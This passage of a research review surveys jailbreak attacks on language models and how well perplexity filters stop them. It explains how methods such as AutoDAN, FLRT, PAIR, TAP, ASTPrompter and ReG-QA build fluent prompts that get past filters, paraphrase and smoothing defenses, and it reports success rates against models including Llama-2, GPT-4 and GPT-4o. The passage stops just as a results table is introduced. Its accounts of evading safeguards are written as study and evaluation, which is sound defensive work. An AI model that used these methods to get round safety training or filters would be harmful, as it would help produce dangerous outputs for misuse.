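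Unlike these detectors, which look for tampering, a perplexity filter checks whether a prompt looks like text at all. Zhu and colleagues found a more encouraging precedent for this kind of check in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* (Schott, Rauber and colleagues, 2018), which used a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits. An ordinary classifier learns which digit is most likely given an image. Schott and colleagues instead trained one generative model per digit to estimate how probable an image is as an example of that digit. Their classifier picks the digit whose model gives the image the highest probability. If all ten models give the image a very low probability, the classifier spreads its confidence evenly over the ten digits.

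This classifier gave no confident answers for images of noise, while ordinary classifiers did. Against the strongest combination of attacks that limited the total change to an image, it kept 80% accuracy, compared with 35% for the best earlier defense and 8% for an ordinary network. When the attacker could change every pixel slightly, its accuracy was only 8%, compared with 88% for the earlier defense, although a variant that first converted each pixel to black or white reached 77%. Schott and colleagues warned that attackers could not compute gradients through their model, which may have made it seem more robust than it was. In a first test on CIFAR10, a collection of small colour photographs, it reached only 54% accuracy even without an attack.

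Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models*, found the same divide between digits and photographs. Their attack on generative classifiers that reject improbable images started from a real image of the wrong class and moved towards the target image. It always failed on MNIST and always succeeded on CIFAR10. This appears to be because the models assigned a blend of two digits a far lower probability than a real digit, so the attack had to cross a region that the detector rejected. They assigned a blend of two photographs a higher probability than either photograph, so the attack met no such region. The paper also constructs a mathematical example in which a generative model matches the true distribution almost perfectly, yet an attacker can alter about half of the inputs without detection.

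Zhu and colleagues argued that text resembles the digits, because developers train language models on enough text to cover nearly everything people might write. This is plausible for gibberish, since a language model gives low probability to random-looking strings, and no one in 2023 had found gibberish that both jailbroke a model and scored as natural text.

The analogy is weaker for readable prompts. Most of the successful attacks on Schott and colleagues' classifier were images that a person might read as either of two digits. When an attacker must turn a 4 into something that looks like a 9, calling it a 9 is hardly a mistake. But a model can understand a readable jailbreak and still give an answer its developers trained it to refuse. A filter that forces attackers to write real sentences therefore doesn't remove the problem, whereas Schott and colleagues' approach nearly does for digits.

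Perplexity filters caught existing gibberish prompts in tests, and others have since confirmed this result. The claim that attackers would struggle to evade the filters rested on tests of one optimizer with one form of penalty, run against small models. Jain and colleagues wrote that better text optimizers would return language models to the situation of image classifiers. Alon and Kamfonas also noted that their method would not help against attacks with the perplexity of human text. Zhu and colleagues changed how the search builds its suffix, and later papers, including *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, successfully adapted attacks to perplexity filters.

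## Can token search be made to produce readable prompts?

Jain and colleagues had penalized perplexity without changing how GCG works, so their search still swapped single tokens inside a string of fixed length. Zhu and colleagues kept GCG's goal, an answer that opens by agreeing, and changed the order in which the search builds the text. Their method, AutoDAN (Zhu), writes the suffix from left to right, one token after another, as a language model writes its answers. (AutoDAN (Liu), which another group published under the same name in the same year, instead evolves handwritten jailbreaks.)

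### Writing from left to right

For each new position, AutoDAN (Zhu) scores a candidate token x by adding two quantities:

score(x) = log p(x | text so far) + w × log p(agreeing opening | text so far, x)

The score for a candidate token x has two parts. The first is the probability of x as the next token after the request and the suffix written so far. The second is GCG's objective, the probability of an agreeing answer if x is added. The weight w sets how much the second part counts. The search draws a token at random, strongly favouring high scores, and repeats this until the best candidate stops changing. It then fixes the token and moves on to the next position.

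Adding the two quantities works because some points in a sentence allow more plausible next tokens than others. After "She bought a new", a model might give "car" a probability of 0.08 and "boat" 0.01. The gap in log probability is about 2.1, so if the jailbreak term adds 3 more to "boat" than to "car", "boat" scores higher. After "once upon a", the model might give "time" 0.99 and every other token at most 0.001. That gap is at least 6.9, so an advantage of 3 isn't enough for another token to overtake "time". The jailbreak term therefore changes the text mainly where there are several plausible tokens, and has little effect elsewhere. In examples from Zhu and colleagues, adding it pushed four of the five most probable tokens out of the top five at a position with many natural continuations, but only one at a position with few.

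The sum also limits how improbable a chosen token can be. If no token's bonus exceeds another's by more than b, then, leaving aside the random draw, a token can be chosen only if its probability is at least e^(−b) times that of the most probable token. For b = 3, that is about one twentieth. If a model is harder to jailbreak, the search needs a larger weight, which raises b and allows less probable tokens.

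The search never changes a token after choosing it, so it also avoids GCG's tendency to break sentences that are already built. However, it can't repair an early choice that turns out badly. It can write more than 200 tokens, though success usually peaked within 50.

### Results on Vicuna and Llama-2

Zhu and colleagues optimized one suffix on 25 harmful requests, tested it on 25 others and averaged the results over five runs. Their filter used Vicuna-13B to compute each suffix's perplexity and blocked those with a perplexity above 884. They chose this threshold because 10% of more than 20,000 real user prompts exceeded it, and the median was 126.

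| Attack on Vicuna-7B | Mean perplexity of the suffix | Success without a filter | Success behind the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | – | 4% | 4% |
| GCG | 287,884 | 96% | 0% |
| GCG with a perplexity penalty | 1,143 | 87% | 21% |
| AutoDAN (Zhu) | 12 | 88% | 88% |

The filter blocked no AutoDAN (Zhu) suffix. To bring the method's success rate below 60%, it would also have had to block more than 90% of the harmless prompts, because the suffixes were easier to predict than most of what users write. So there are jailbreaks for Vicuna-7B to which Vicuna-13B assigns high probability, and a better search could find them, as Jain and colleagues had suspected.

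The result has two limitations. The filter model is a larger version of the model under attack, so a suffix that is probable under the smaller model will usually be probable under the larger one too. A filter built on an unrelated model might have assigned higher perplexities. Keyword matching also inflates the success rates. In a separate test, two of the researchers labelled 200 answers from Vicuna-7B and judged 86% to be successful jailbreaks, while keyword matching counted 97%. For 200 answers from GPT-4 to the same kind of suffix, the figures were 10.5% and 23.5%.

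With the filter in place, the attack also succeeded 89% of the time on Guanaco-7B and 96% on Pythia-12B. GCG with a penalty reached 70% and 79%, so the gap between the two attacks was much smaller than on Vicuna. These results are weak evidence, since Guanaco already complied with 28% of the unmodified requests and Pythia with most of them.

When the search optimized on only one request, readable suffixes transferred better to new requests. AutoDAN (Zhu) succeeded on 78% of unseen requests against Vicuna-7B, compared with 44% for GCG and 34% for GCG with a penalty. This is probably because the content of the readable suffixes applies to many requests. Although the search started from scratch, many of its suffixes resemble tricks that people had already invented, such as moving the request into a fictional setting or prescribing the format of the answer in detail. The same suffixes worked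 on commercial models of 2023 without further optimization, succeeding on 57% of requests against GPT-3.5 in the human-labelled test.

Llama-2-7B-Chat is a better test because it refused every unmodified request in this study. Zhu and colleagues optimized on one request at a time, tested on 25 others and used GPT-4 as the judge. With the weight that had been enough for the other models, the suffixes had a mean perplexity of 225 and succeeded on only 11% of unseen requests. A larger weight raised the success rate to 35%, but it also raised the mean perplexity to 769, with a standard deviation of 576. The filter's threshold was 884, so it would probably have blocked many of these suffixes. GCG succeeded on 12% of unseen requests, and GCG with a penalty on 0%.

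AutoDAN (Zhu) was therefore the best of the three on Llama-2, but Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that it gave up some fluency to get there. They also found that optimizing on several requests, which should have helped, made the suffixes worse on Llama-2. They suspected a fault in their own implementation, so their low numbers may understate what the method can do.

### What a perplexity penalty rewards

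*FLRT* (Thompson and Sklar, 2024) targets models with stronger safety training, including Llama-2-7B and Microsoft's Phi-3-mini. Its search can insert, delete, swap and append tokens, both before and after the request. It draws its candidates from a language model's predictions, so most of them fit the surrounding text.

Thompson and Sklar first had to replace GCG's objective. On these models, a prompt could push the loss almost to zero and still fail, because the model opened by agreeing and then refused in the next sentence. Often the search had written part of the desired opening into the prompt, and the model repeated it. They therefore fine-tuned a copy of each model to comply with harmful requests. Their search forces only the first few tokens of the answer, and for the rest it looks for prompts that make the original model respond as the copy does.

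To make the prompts more fluent, they penalized the perplexity of the whole user message, as measured by the model under attack. The penalty lowered perplexity but often did not make the text more readable. Some prompts repeated a single token dozens of times, like the earlier message made of the word "tea". Others looked like nonsense to people but still had low perplexity. One prompt with both faults had a perplexity of 17.6 under Llama-2-7B.

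Long prompts that started from random tokens failed in another way. Patches of English, French and Japanese formed separately and grew until they met, which Thompson and Sklar compare to crystallization. The joins barely raise perplexity, because it is averaged over the whole prompt and only a few tokens are improbable. Removing a join means rewriting a whole patch, and a search that changes one token at a time finds no improvement in the intermediate steps. Starting from an empty string or from text that a person had written avoided the problem.

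These failures have a common cause. Perplexity separates GCG's strings from users' prompts so well because neither was optimized to lower it. In text that wasn't optimized for it, low perplexity and readability usually go together. A search that lowers perplexity for over a thousand steps will find the exceptions, because it keeps whatever scores well and the score doesn't distinguish a good sentence from a loop. Likewise, the agreeing opening usually precedes compliance when nobody is optimizing for it, but the search found ways to produce the opening without the compliance.

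Perplexity can also be high for text that people understand easily. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* gives the example of a misspelled but perfectly clear film review, and warns against using perplexity to judge whether people would notice a change to a text. A defender who relies on a perplexity filter can therefore block clear text and let nonsense through. Low-perplexity nonsense is good enough for an attacker who only has to get past such a filter, and Thompson and Sklar point out that text fluent only in patches will also do. Getting past the filter is therefore poor evidence that a jailbreak exists in text that a person would write.

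### Several models and a charge for repetition

People, or a language model asked to grade the text, would judge readability best, but Thompson and Sklar considered both impractical for a search that tests so many candidates. Instead, they made perplexity harder to exploit in two ways.

Thompson and Sklar averaged the perplexity over two or three different models, because a string may owe its high probability to a quirk of one model that the others are much less likely to share. Averaging does little against repetition, because every language model learns to assign high probability to repeated tokens. Thompson and Sklar therefore also added a penalty for repeated tokens that grows faster than the number of repeats, and set it high enough to cancel the typical reduction in perplexity from repeating a token once more. The penalty is crude because it also applies to ordinary text that reuses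 words such as "the", and they suggest correcting for how common each token is.

The paper's headline success rates come from runs without these two changes, and Thompson and Sklar say the prompts from those runs contain frequent repetitions. Those runs produced a separate prompt for each of 520 requests. With the changes, the search produced a single prompt, optimized on ten requests and three models at once, which Thompson and Sklar then tried on new requests. GPT-4o judged the answers in both cases.

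| Model | Separate prompts, without the changes: success | Perplexity | One shared prompt, with the changes: success | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 99% | 13 | 90% | 106 |
| Llama-2-7B | 96% | 33 | 90% | 124 |
| Phi-3-mini | 95% | 287 | 88% | 123 |
| Llama-3-8B | 93% | 33 | 3% | 242 |

A prompt that must work for every request and on three models is harder to find than one written for a single request and model, so the difference between the two halves of the table does not show how much readability lowers the success rate. The figure for Llama-3-8B is low because the search for the shared prompt did not include that model. The shared prompt also succeeded on 69% of requests against GPT-3.5 Turbo and on 12% to 15% against three versions of GPT-4. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier.

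It is debatable whether the shared prompt is readable. The request follows a long, dreamlike passage that makes sense phrase by phrase but has no overall point, and Thompson and Sklar write that they are unsure what to make of it. A shorter run of garbled formatting instructions comes after the request. In their tests, deleting the long passage cut the success rate against Llama-2 from 90% to 43%, while deleting only the garbled instructions cut it to 1%. The attack therefore depended more on its less readable part, and windowed perplexity would be a fairer test of that part than the whole-message figures in the table.

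### Other fluent optimizers and later measurements

*COLD-Attack* (Guo, Yu and colleagues, 2024) adjusts every position of the suffix at once. It represents the suffix as continuous scores over the vocabulary and converts it to text only at the end, with a language model's help. On 50 requests to Llama-2-7B, with GPT-4 as judge, the method succeeded on 66% at a perplexity of 25 under Vicuna-7B. GCG reached 68% at a perplexity of 5,740. Guo and colleagues also ran AutoDAN (Zhu), which reached 68% at a perplexity of 152. That success rate is about twice what Zhu and colleagues had reported for unseen requests. Guo and colleagues searched for a new suffix for each request, which is easier, but that can't explain the whole difference, because Zhu and colleagues' suffixes succeeded only 31% of the time even on the requests used for the search.

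Two months later, *Don't Say No* (2024) still claimed that no attack could combine low perplexity with success on well-defended models such as Llama-2, citing Jain and colleagues and its own experiments. The results of Guo and colleagues, and then of Thompson and Sklar, contradict this if low perplexity is all the claim requires of a prompt.

BEAST, introduced by Sadasivan, Saha and colleagues (2024) in *Fast Adversarial Attacks on Language Models In One GPU Minute*, also writes from left to right, but it samples candidates from the attacked model's own predictions and needs no gradients. Given one minute per request on a single graphics processor, it succeeded on 89% of requests against Vicuna-7B. The rate was 70% with a filter whose threshold was the highest perplexity among the plain harmful requests. A second minute raised the unfiltered rate to 96% but left the filtered rate at 70%.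 Against Llama-2-7B, BEAST succeeded on only 9% of requests after one minute and 12% after two. These rates count a request as a success if any of five answers contained no refusal phrase. Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026), in *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, report partial success in detecting a mixture of optimized suffixes that includes BEAST's.

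Fluency and effectiveness also conflict outside jailbreaking. Melamed and colleagues searched for prompts that could substitute for harmless ones. When they added a fluency penalty, the prompts they found contained fewer strange tokens but reproduced the original prompts' answers less well.

More recent measurements mostly support the view that low perplexity helps an attack but doesn't guarantee success. *Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack* (2025) tested four older attacks against a filter that checks the most improbable stretch of a prompt. COLD-Attack, the only one of the four that optimizes for fluency, kept a 26% success rate, and the others fell to zero. But COLD-Attack dropped to 1% against a defense that randomly alters characters in several copies of the prompt and takes a majority vote, and to 4% against paraphrasing. The paper attributes these drops to the length of COLD-Attack's 20-token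 suffixes. The paper's own suffixes average about three tokens, and it argues that a short, ordinary phrase survives such changes more easily.

*All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* (2026) tracked prompts while an attack was being optimized against several models. A prompt's perplexity was a weak predictor of failure except above 100, and some high-perplexity prompts still succeeded. The perplexity of the model's answer was a much better predictor, since incoherent answers were rarely harmful.

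*Diffusion LLMs are Natural Adversaries for any LLM* (2025) generated prompts with language models that can fill in text in any order, giving them the desired answer and having them write a matching prompt. Under the attacked model, these prompts had about the same perplexity as harmless ones. Perplexity alone does not show that a prompt is meaningful, as Thompson and Sklar's repetitive prompts demonstrate, but the paper's conclusion that its prompts are meaningful is safer because a language model generated them and no search was pushing their perplexity down.

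*GASP* (Basani and Zhang, 2024) showed 52 participants, mostly university students, 20 prompts from four attacks without saying which attack had produced which. GASP's prompts took 79% of the votes for the easiest to read, and AdvPrompter's took 16%. Both methods train a language model to write the suffix. Participants often found the prompts from GCG and AutoDAN harder to interpret, and more often flagged them as suspicious. The AutoDAN in this survey appears to be AutoDAN (Liu), so the survey probably did not test the suffixes of Zhu and colleagues.

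## Can a language model write the jailbreak in ordinary prose?

AutoDAN (Zhu), FLRT and similar optimizers build or edit a prompt token by token, and they have to balance jailbreak success against fluency. An attacker can skip this balancing by having a language model write complete prompts and keeping the ones that work.

GCG searches over all token strings, almost all of which are gibberish. When a language model writes the prompts instead, it samples each token from its own predictions, so its text is nearly always probable under that model, and the search only has to choose among its samples. The attacker also needs no gradients, so the approach works on commercial models that only accept and return text.

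An attacker who samples prompts from a language model finds only what the model tends to write. If one sample in a million would jailbreak the target, a hundred samples have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of including such a prompt. The attacker can draw more samples, or make working prompts more common by instructing the model, giving it feedback or training it further. Those last three methods also change how the model writes, and its prompts may be less like ordinary text.

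### Plain sampling

In *Jailbreaks as Inference-Time Alignment* (2026), Beetham, Chakraborty and colleagues tested the simplest version of this approach, which they call LIAR. They had GPT-2 continue each harmful request for a sentence or two, then sent the request and the continuation to the target model. They counted an attempt as a success if the answer contained no refusal phrase. GPT-2 received no instructions, no training for the task and no information about the target. Its continuations read like fragments of blogs and help pages.

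The LIAR paper compares its method with AdvPrompter. AdvPrompter's training alternates between searching for a suffix that makes an agreeing answer likely for each training request and fine-tuning the attacker's model to write such suffixes. Training takes about 22 hours, after which the model writes a suffix in about an eighth of a second, while GCG needs about 15 minutes for each one.

The table shows the share of 104 harmful requests on which each method succeeded at least once. For the last four targets, Beetham and colleagues reused the AdvPrompter model they had trained against Vicuna-7B.

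| Target | LIAR, 1 try | LIAR, 100 tries | AdvPrompter, 1 try | AdvPrompter, 100 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 13% | 97% | 27% | 98% |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.65% | 4% | 1% | 29% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | – | 96% | – | 94% |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | – | 47% | – | 59% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | – | 59% | – | 62% |
| GPT-4.1 | – | 37% | – | 62% |

Without a suffix, 100 tries against Vicuna-7B succeeded on only 7% of requests, so GPT-2's stray sentences accounted for most of the successes. They did little against Llama-2. If every try against that model had the same independent 0.65% chance of success, 100 tries would succeed on about 48% of requests, but they succeeded on only four of the 104. A few requests therefore account for nearly all the successes, and GPT-2 rarely writes a suffix that works for the others.

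GPT-4.1, from 2025, is the newest model that any study in this section attacked, and OpenAI has released newer generations since. The rates on the newer targets are also hard to interpret, because the paper reports no results for unmodified requests on them. LIAR succeeded on 96% of requests against Llama 3.3 but only 7% against the earlier Llama 3, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

Keyword matching probably inflates all of these rates. When Beetham and colleagues checked about five times as much text instead of only the opening of each answer, the rate against Vicuna-7B after 100 tries fell from 96% to 88%. They label one of their examples a false positive because the model merely finished the last sentence of the suffix. They also warn that a long continuation can drift until the prompt asks for something else.

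LIAR's suffixes are easy to predict. The paper reports average perplexities over six targets of 2.1 for LIAR's, 29 for AdvPrompter's and about 95,000 for GCG's. A perplexity of 2.1 would make each token about as predictable as a coin toss, which doesn't fit the examples, so the figure may be the natural logarithm of the perplexity. The perplexity would then be about 8, still the lowest of the three.

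The variety of the samples matters too. With the chat version of Llama-2 as the attacker's model, the first try succeeded on 33% of requests against Vicuna-7B, but 100 tries reached only 41%. The version of Llama-2 without chat training succeeded on 12% at the first try and 97% after 100. Chat training seems to make a model's suffixes better on average but too much alike for repeated sampling to help. (The paper also derives a bound on how far LIAR falls short of an ideal attacker.)

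### Rewriting with feedback

PAIR, which Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, gives an attacker language model a goal and instructions to pursue it through role-play, logical argument or appeals to authority. The attacker writes a prompt, the target answers it, and a judge decides whether the answer complies. If it doesn't, the attacker receives the prompt, the answer and the verdict, and writes a new version. Many conversations run in parallel. Using role-play alone, PAIR could achieve 82 of its 88 successes against Vicuna-13B.

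Chao and colleagues tested PAIR on the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench, with at most 90 tries per request. PAIR succeeded on 88% of requests against Vicuna-13B, 73% against Gemini Pro, 51% against GPT-3.5 and 48% against GPT-4, but on at most 4% against each of Llama-2 and two Claude models. GCG succeeded on 56% against Vicuna-13B and used about 256,000 model evaluations per request. All of these target models date from 2023 or early 2024.

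The judge was Llama Guard, a safety classifier. On 100 expert-labelled answers, it missed 47% of the jailbreaks and misclassified 7% of the other answers as jailbreaks. These false positives matter more here because PAIR stops at the first answer the judge classifies as a jailbreak. If each of 90 failed tries had an independent 7% chance of being misclassified, nearly every run would end in a false success. The scores of 4% and below show that the judge seldom misclassifies outright refusals. It might misclassify vague or half-compliant answers, and a long search will produce more of them.

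Feedback contributes less to PAIR's success than its design suggests. Chao and colleagues found that PAIR was most likely to succeed in the first or second round of a conversation. Beetham and colleagues reran PAIR against GPT-3.5 with 90 prompts per request. It succeeded on 98.8% of requests with feedback and on 92.7% when the attacker wrote each prompt independently. PAIR therefore also works mostly by sampling from a model instructed to persuade. The rerun's success rate was nearly double the 51% originally reported against GPT-3.5. It used the same attacker and judge but different harmful requests, so the choice of requests alone may change a success rate substantially.

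*Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis et al., 2023) added more variety to PAIR's sampling. In its method, TAP, the attacker writes several variants of a prompt in each round. An evaluator model discards those that look unlikely to work before they reach the target, and after the target responds, it keeps the most promising of the rest for the next round. TAP succeeded on 90% of requests against GPT-4 with about 29 queries each, while the best earlier method reached 60% with about 38. Against GPT-4o, the success rates were 94% and 78%. Variety accounts for most of TAP's success. With only one variant per round, success against GPT-4-Turbo fell from 84% to 48%. Discarding mainly reduces the number of queries, which nearly doubled without it, while success stayed within 12 points of the full method.

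PAIR's prompts read as English, and most pass a perplexity filter. Chao and colleagues replayed the successful prompts behind a filter whose threshold was the highest perplexity among the plain requests. PAIR's success rate fell from 88% to 81% against Vicuna-13B and from 48% to 40% against GPT-4, while GCG's rate against Vicuna-13B fell from 56% to 3%. The exception was GPT-3.5, where PAIR's rate fell from 51% to 17%, and Chao and colleagues don't explain why. PAIR had no chance to adapt to the filter, so these figures are closer to a minimum for its success rate behind one.

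### Rewarding likely text

Attackers can also train a model to prefer probable text. In *ASTPrompter* (2024), Hardy, Liu and colleagues had an attacker's model continue a harmless conversation from Reddit, after which the target continued from there. They trained the attacker on this reward:

reward = unsafety of the target's text + unsafety of both texts together + γ × average log probability of the attacker's text

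Llama Guard scores unsafety. The target model supplies the probability of the attacker's text, so the attacker learns to write what the target might have written. In each training step, the attacker writes two continuations, and training shifts it towards the one with the higher reward.

The targets had no safety training, so these prompts are not jailbreaks, but the experiment isolates how a prompt's probability and its success interact. When ASTPrompter attacked Llama 3.1 8B, 39% of the target's replies were unsafe, compared with 2.6% for an untrained attacker and 5.7% for AdvPrompter. The paper reports average log perplexities, which correspond to perplexities of about 39 for ASTPrompter, 21 for the untrained attacker and 83 for AdvPrompter. ASTPrompter's perplexity is nearly double the untrained attacker's, although Hardy and colleagues call the increase, which is 0.6 on the logarithmic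 scale, almost no change.

Attackers whose training reward put less weight on probability wrote less probable text. But among the prompts from any one method, the more probable ones succeeded more often. Together, these findings suggest that training only for success pushes a model towards improbable text even though improbable text doesn't work better.

In the same study, prompts that people had written to provoke a chatbot had a perplexity of about 72, more than three times that of the untrained model's text. Language models usually find model-written prose easier to predict than people's writing, so a prompt with very low perplexity may be typical of a model's writing and still unlike what users send.

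### Questions without an attacker's goal

All of these methods steer the search towards a harmful or compliant answer, even if only by choosing which sample to keep. In *Does Safety Training of LLMs Generalize to Semantically Related Natural Prompts?*, Addepalli, Yerram and colleagues (2025) removed that goal from the writing of the prompts. They tested whether a model that refuses a harmful question also refuses natural questions on the same subject. Their method, ReG-QA, comes closest among these studies to a test without an adversarial optimizer.

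In ReG-QA, a version of Google's PaLM 2 without safety training writes many answers to one of JailbreakBench's 100 requests. A judge keeps the answers that are harmful and long enough. GPT-4o then reads each one and writes ten different questions that the answer would respond to. Addepalli and colleagues repeated this until they had about 1,000 distinct questions per request. They never told GPT-4o to get past a refusal, and they used no feedback from the target model.

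As a control, GPT-4o paraphrased each request about 1,000 times. This separates the effect of new wording from the effect of details taken from the answers. The original request was also sent 100 times. The table gives the share of requests for which at least one, or at least ten, of the 1,000 questions got an answer the judge labeled harmful.

| Target | Original request, 100 tries | Paraphrases, at least 1 | Paraphrases, at least 10 | ReG-QA, at least 1 | ReG-QA, at least 10 |
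|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3% | 67% | 38% | 89% | 68% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 2% | 53% | 24% | 91% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 3% | 68% | 33% | 89% | 68% |
| GPT-3.5 | 40% | 92% | 84% | 99% | 89% |

The first three models refused the original requests almost every time. Addepalli and colleagues suspect this is because developers had used these requests in training. Rewording alone still succeeded on more than half of the requests. Adding details from the answers raised the success rate further, by a wide margin at the stricter threshold. GPT-3.5 was easier to jailbreak from the start, and on that model rewording alone produced about twice as many working prompts per request as ReG-QA did.

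This fits what *Jailbroken* called mismatched generalization. Refusal seems to depend partly on features of the questions used in training, and a question built from a harmful answer can have different features. The paper also reports that GPT-4o refuses the original requests but readily writes the questions when shown a harmful answer.

A stricter test counted a question only if the target gave a harmful answer at least three times out of four. ReG-QA succeeded on 82% of requests against GPT-4, 93% against GPT-3.5 and 82% against Gemma 2 27B, while the paraphrases succeeded on 41%, 66% and 36%. The best attack on JailbreakBench's public leaderboard, which combines a handwritten template with a randomly searched suffix, reached 78% against the same version of GPT-4 with a similar number of queries. The comparison is inexact because the leaderboard has the target always give its most probable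 answer.

### Stability when a defense changes the prompt

Several defenses alter a prompt before the model answers it, on the theory that optimized prompts depend on their exact wording. One removes words that aren't in a dictionary, and another replaces words with synonyms. A third, SmoothLLM, described earlier, takes a majority vote over randomly altered copies of the prompt. Addepalli and colleagues compared four attacks on GPT-3.5 against each of these defenses.

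| Attack on GPT-3.5 | No defense | SmoothLLM | Synonyms | Dictionary words only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReG-QA | 95% | 82% | 84% | 88% |
| Template with random search | 93% | 4% | 5% | 11% |
| PAIR | 71% | 5% | 21% | 18% |
| GCG | 47% | 0% | 15% | 9% |

PAIR's prompts are fluent but still lost most of their success, so fluency alone doesn't make an attack stable. A PAIR prompt may depend on the details of an invented scene, whereas a short question keeps its meaning when you replace one of its words with a synonym.

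The comparison favours ReG-QA in two ways, however. Against GPT-3.5 it found an average of 123 working questions per request, and a defense has to stop all of them to lower the success rate. PAIR stops at its first success, so a defense has only one prompt to stop. The ReG-QA evaluation also used different models in the defenses and as the judge, so part of the gap may come from that difference.

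### What ReG-QA's questions show

ReG-QA's questions are close to ordinary ones by the paper's measures. The paper used Gemma 2 9B to compute the log likelihood of the least probable five-word stretch in each prompt, with scores closer to zero meaning more probable text. The original requests averaged −48, ReG-QA's questions −55, PAIR's prompts −58, AdvPrompter's −106 and GCG's −145. AdvPrompter's prompts had an average perplexity of only 29 in Beetham and colleagues' comparison, but a prompt with low average perplexity can still contain an improbable stretch. The AdvPrompter example in Addepalli and colleagues' paper contains brackets and fragments of a web address. Further training can thus move a model away from ordinary language, even though every suffix it writes is probable under the model itself.

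Length separates PAIR from ReG-QA better than likelihood does. PAIR's prompts averaged about 500 characters, compared with 101 for ReG-QA's questions and 86 for the original requests. When GPT-4o compared successful prompts from several attacks, it picked ReG-QA's question as the most natural and direct for 96% of requests. This result was almost certain, because GPT-4o's instructions ruled out the invented scenarios and meaningless text that the other attacks rely on.

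None of this shows that users send such questions. Addepalli and colleagues use pretraining text as a stand-in for users' prompts and don't compare their questions with any record of real ones. Many of the questions include details from an answer, which someone asking for the first time wouldn't know. Trying 1,000 questions per request is also a search, even without feedback. On average, 3.6% of the questions worked on GPT-4o, 1.9% on Gemma 2 9B and 4.5% on Qwen2.5-72B. A person who asked one of them would usually get a refusal or a harmless answer, though a service with millions of users receives a great many questions.

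Because these shares are so small, the judge's errors also matter. The judge, GPT-4o-mini with JailbreakBench's instructions, was tested on 300 answers that people had labelled, and it wrongly classified 10.5% of the safe ones as harmful. If it made that error equally often on every answer, its mistakes alone could produce more successes than the study counted. The true error rate is probably lower in this setting, because many answers are plain refusals, which are easy to recognize. The stricter test also removes one-off errors, but not answers that the judge misclassifies every time. Human labels on a sample of the successes would show how many were real, but the paper doesn't report any.

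Another problem is that the judge compared each answer with the new question, not the original request. The judge also had to find the new question harmful, but a mildly harmful question can ask for much less than the request it came from. One question the paper lists as a successful jailbreak asks in general terms how criminals use infected computers for surveillance, which a security textbook might also explain. Su and colleagues would not count an attack that changes what the prompt asks for, and PAIR and TAP at least try to get an answer to the original request.

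Addepalli and colleagues used a model that turns text into vectors to measure how similar each question was to the original request. When they counted only questions with a similarity of at least 0.7, where 1 means that the vectors point in the same direction, ReG-QA still succeeded on close to 80% of requests against GPT-3.5. The success rate fell as they raised the threshold. The result shows that GPT-3.5's refusals don't reliably extend to similar questions. Because two questions on the same subject can have similar vectors but ask for quite different things, it doesn't show how often those questions obtain what the original request asked for.

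## How much does staying close to natural text cost the attacker?

PAIR lost little of its success behind a perplexity filter on most targets, while AutoDAN (Zhu) produced less fluent prompts when its target was harder to jailbreak. These results come from studies with different models, requests, judges and budgets, so they can't be combined to estimate how much success an attacker loses by keeping prompts fluent. Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2025) measured this loss directly in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*. They ran five attacks on the same requests and models, applied the same filter to every attack, and changed each attack to search only among prompts that pass the filter. Their ten target models date from 2023 and 2024, so the success rates are an outdated guide to current chatbots.

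### A filter made of word pairs

Boreiko and colleagues did not use a neural language model for their filter. They counted how often each token follows each other token in about a trillion tokens of books, scientific papers, forum posts, web pages, encyclopedia text and computer code. Their model predicts a token from the one before it and ignores everything earlier:

p(b | a) = (times b follows a) / (times a occurs)

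The model counts pairs of consecutive tokens, called bigrams, and adds one to every count so that a pair missing from the corpus gets a tiny probability instead of zero. The filter computes perplexity from the seven bigrams in every stretch of eight consecutive tokens and blocks the prompt if any stretch scores above 38,276.

This model has advantages over a neural one. A prompt gets the same score whichever chat model it targets, so results for different targets are comparable. Scoring takes only a table lookup, and anyone can check which pair raised a score and where in the corpus that pair occurs. Boreiko and colleagues also argue that a neural filter would itself be vulnerable to adversarial inputs. Using more than one preceding token made the filter worse, because many of the longer sequences in ordinary text are missing from the corpus, which makes ordinary text harder to tell apart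 from GCG suffixes.

The threshold was chosen so that 99.9% of ten million eight-token stretches of held-out text would pass. At that threshold, 99.9% of 27,630 ordinary instructions, scored as whole prompts, also passed. None of the 95 GCG suffixes used to choose the window length passed.

This threshold is very lenient. It exceeds 32,000, the perplexity of guessing uniformly among the tokenizer's tokens, so a prompt can pass even if its word pairs are, on average, slightly less probable than under random guessing. Because the filter averages over pairs, a prompt can also pass with a few very strange ones. Suppose that the ordinary pairs in a stretch each have probability 1/100, and that the strange pairs each have a probability of about one in a billion, because they never occur in the corpus and their first word occurs a billion times. The perplexity is 1,000 with one strange pair and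 10,000 with two. The filter blocks the stretch only when there are three, which raise the perplexity to 100,000.

### Five attacks with and without the filter

Boreiko and colleagues took 300 harmful requests, none about copyright, from *HarmBench* (2024), a benchmark that also supplies a judge and implementations of many attacks. They targeted six Llama models, two Gemma models, Starling-7B and Vicuna-13B. A system prompt is a standing instruction that a provider places before the conversation, and each model received the cautious one that Meta wrote for Llama-2. The attacker could send one message but could not remove the system prompt or write the start of the answer.

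The five attacks were GCG, AutoDAN (Liu), BEAST, PAIR and random search (PRS), which comes from Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2024), *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*. PRS puts the harmful request into a handwritten template and adds a suffix. It changes a few neighbouring tokens of the suffix at random and keeps each change that makes a chosen first token of the answer more probable. This requires only that token's probability from the target model, not gradients.

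Boreiko and colleagues adapted each attack to reject candidates that fail the filter. GCG shortlists only swaps that pass. Random search draws its replacements from common word pairs and keeps a change only if it passes and improves the attack. PAIR's attacker language model writes another prompt when the filter blocks the last one, and AutoDAN (Liu) and BEAST similarly discard failing candidates. The table gives average success rates over the ten models.

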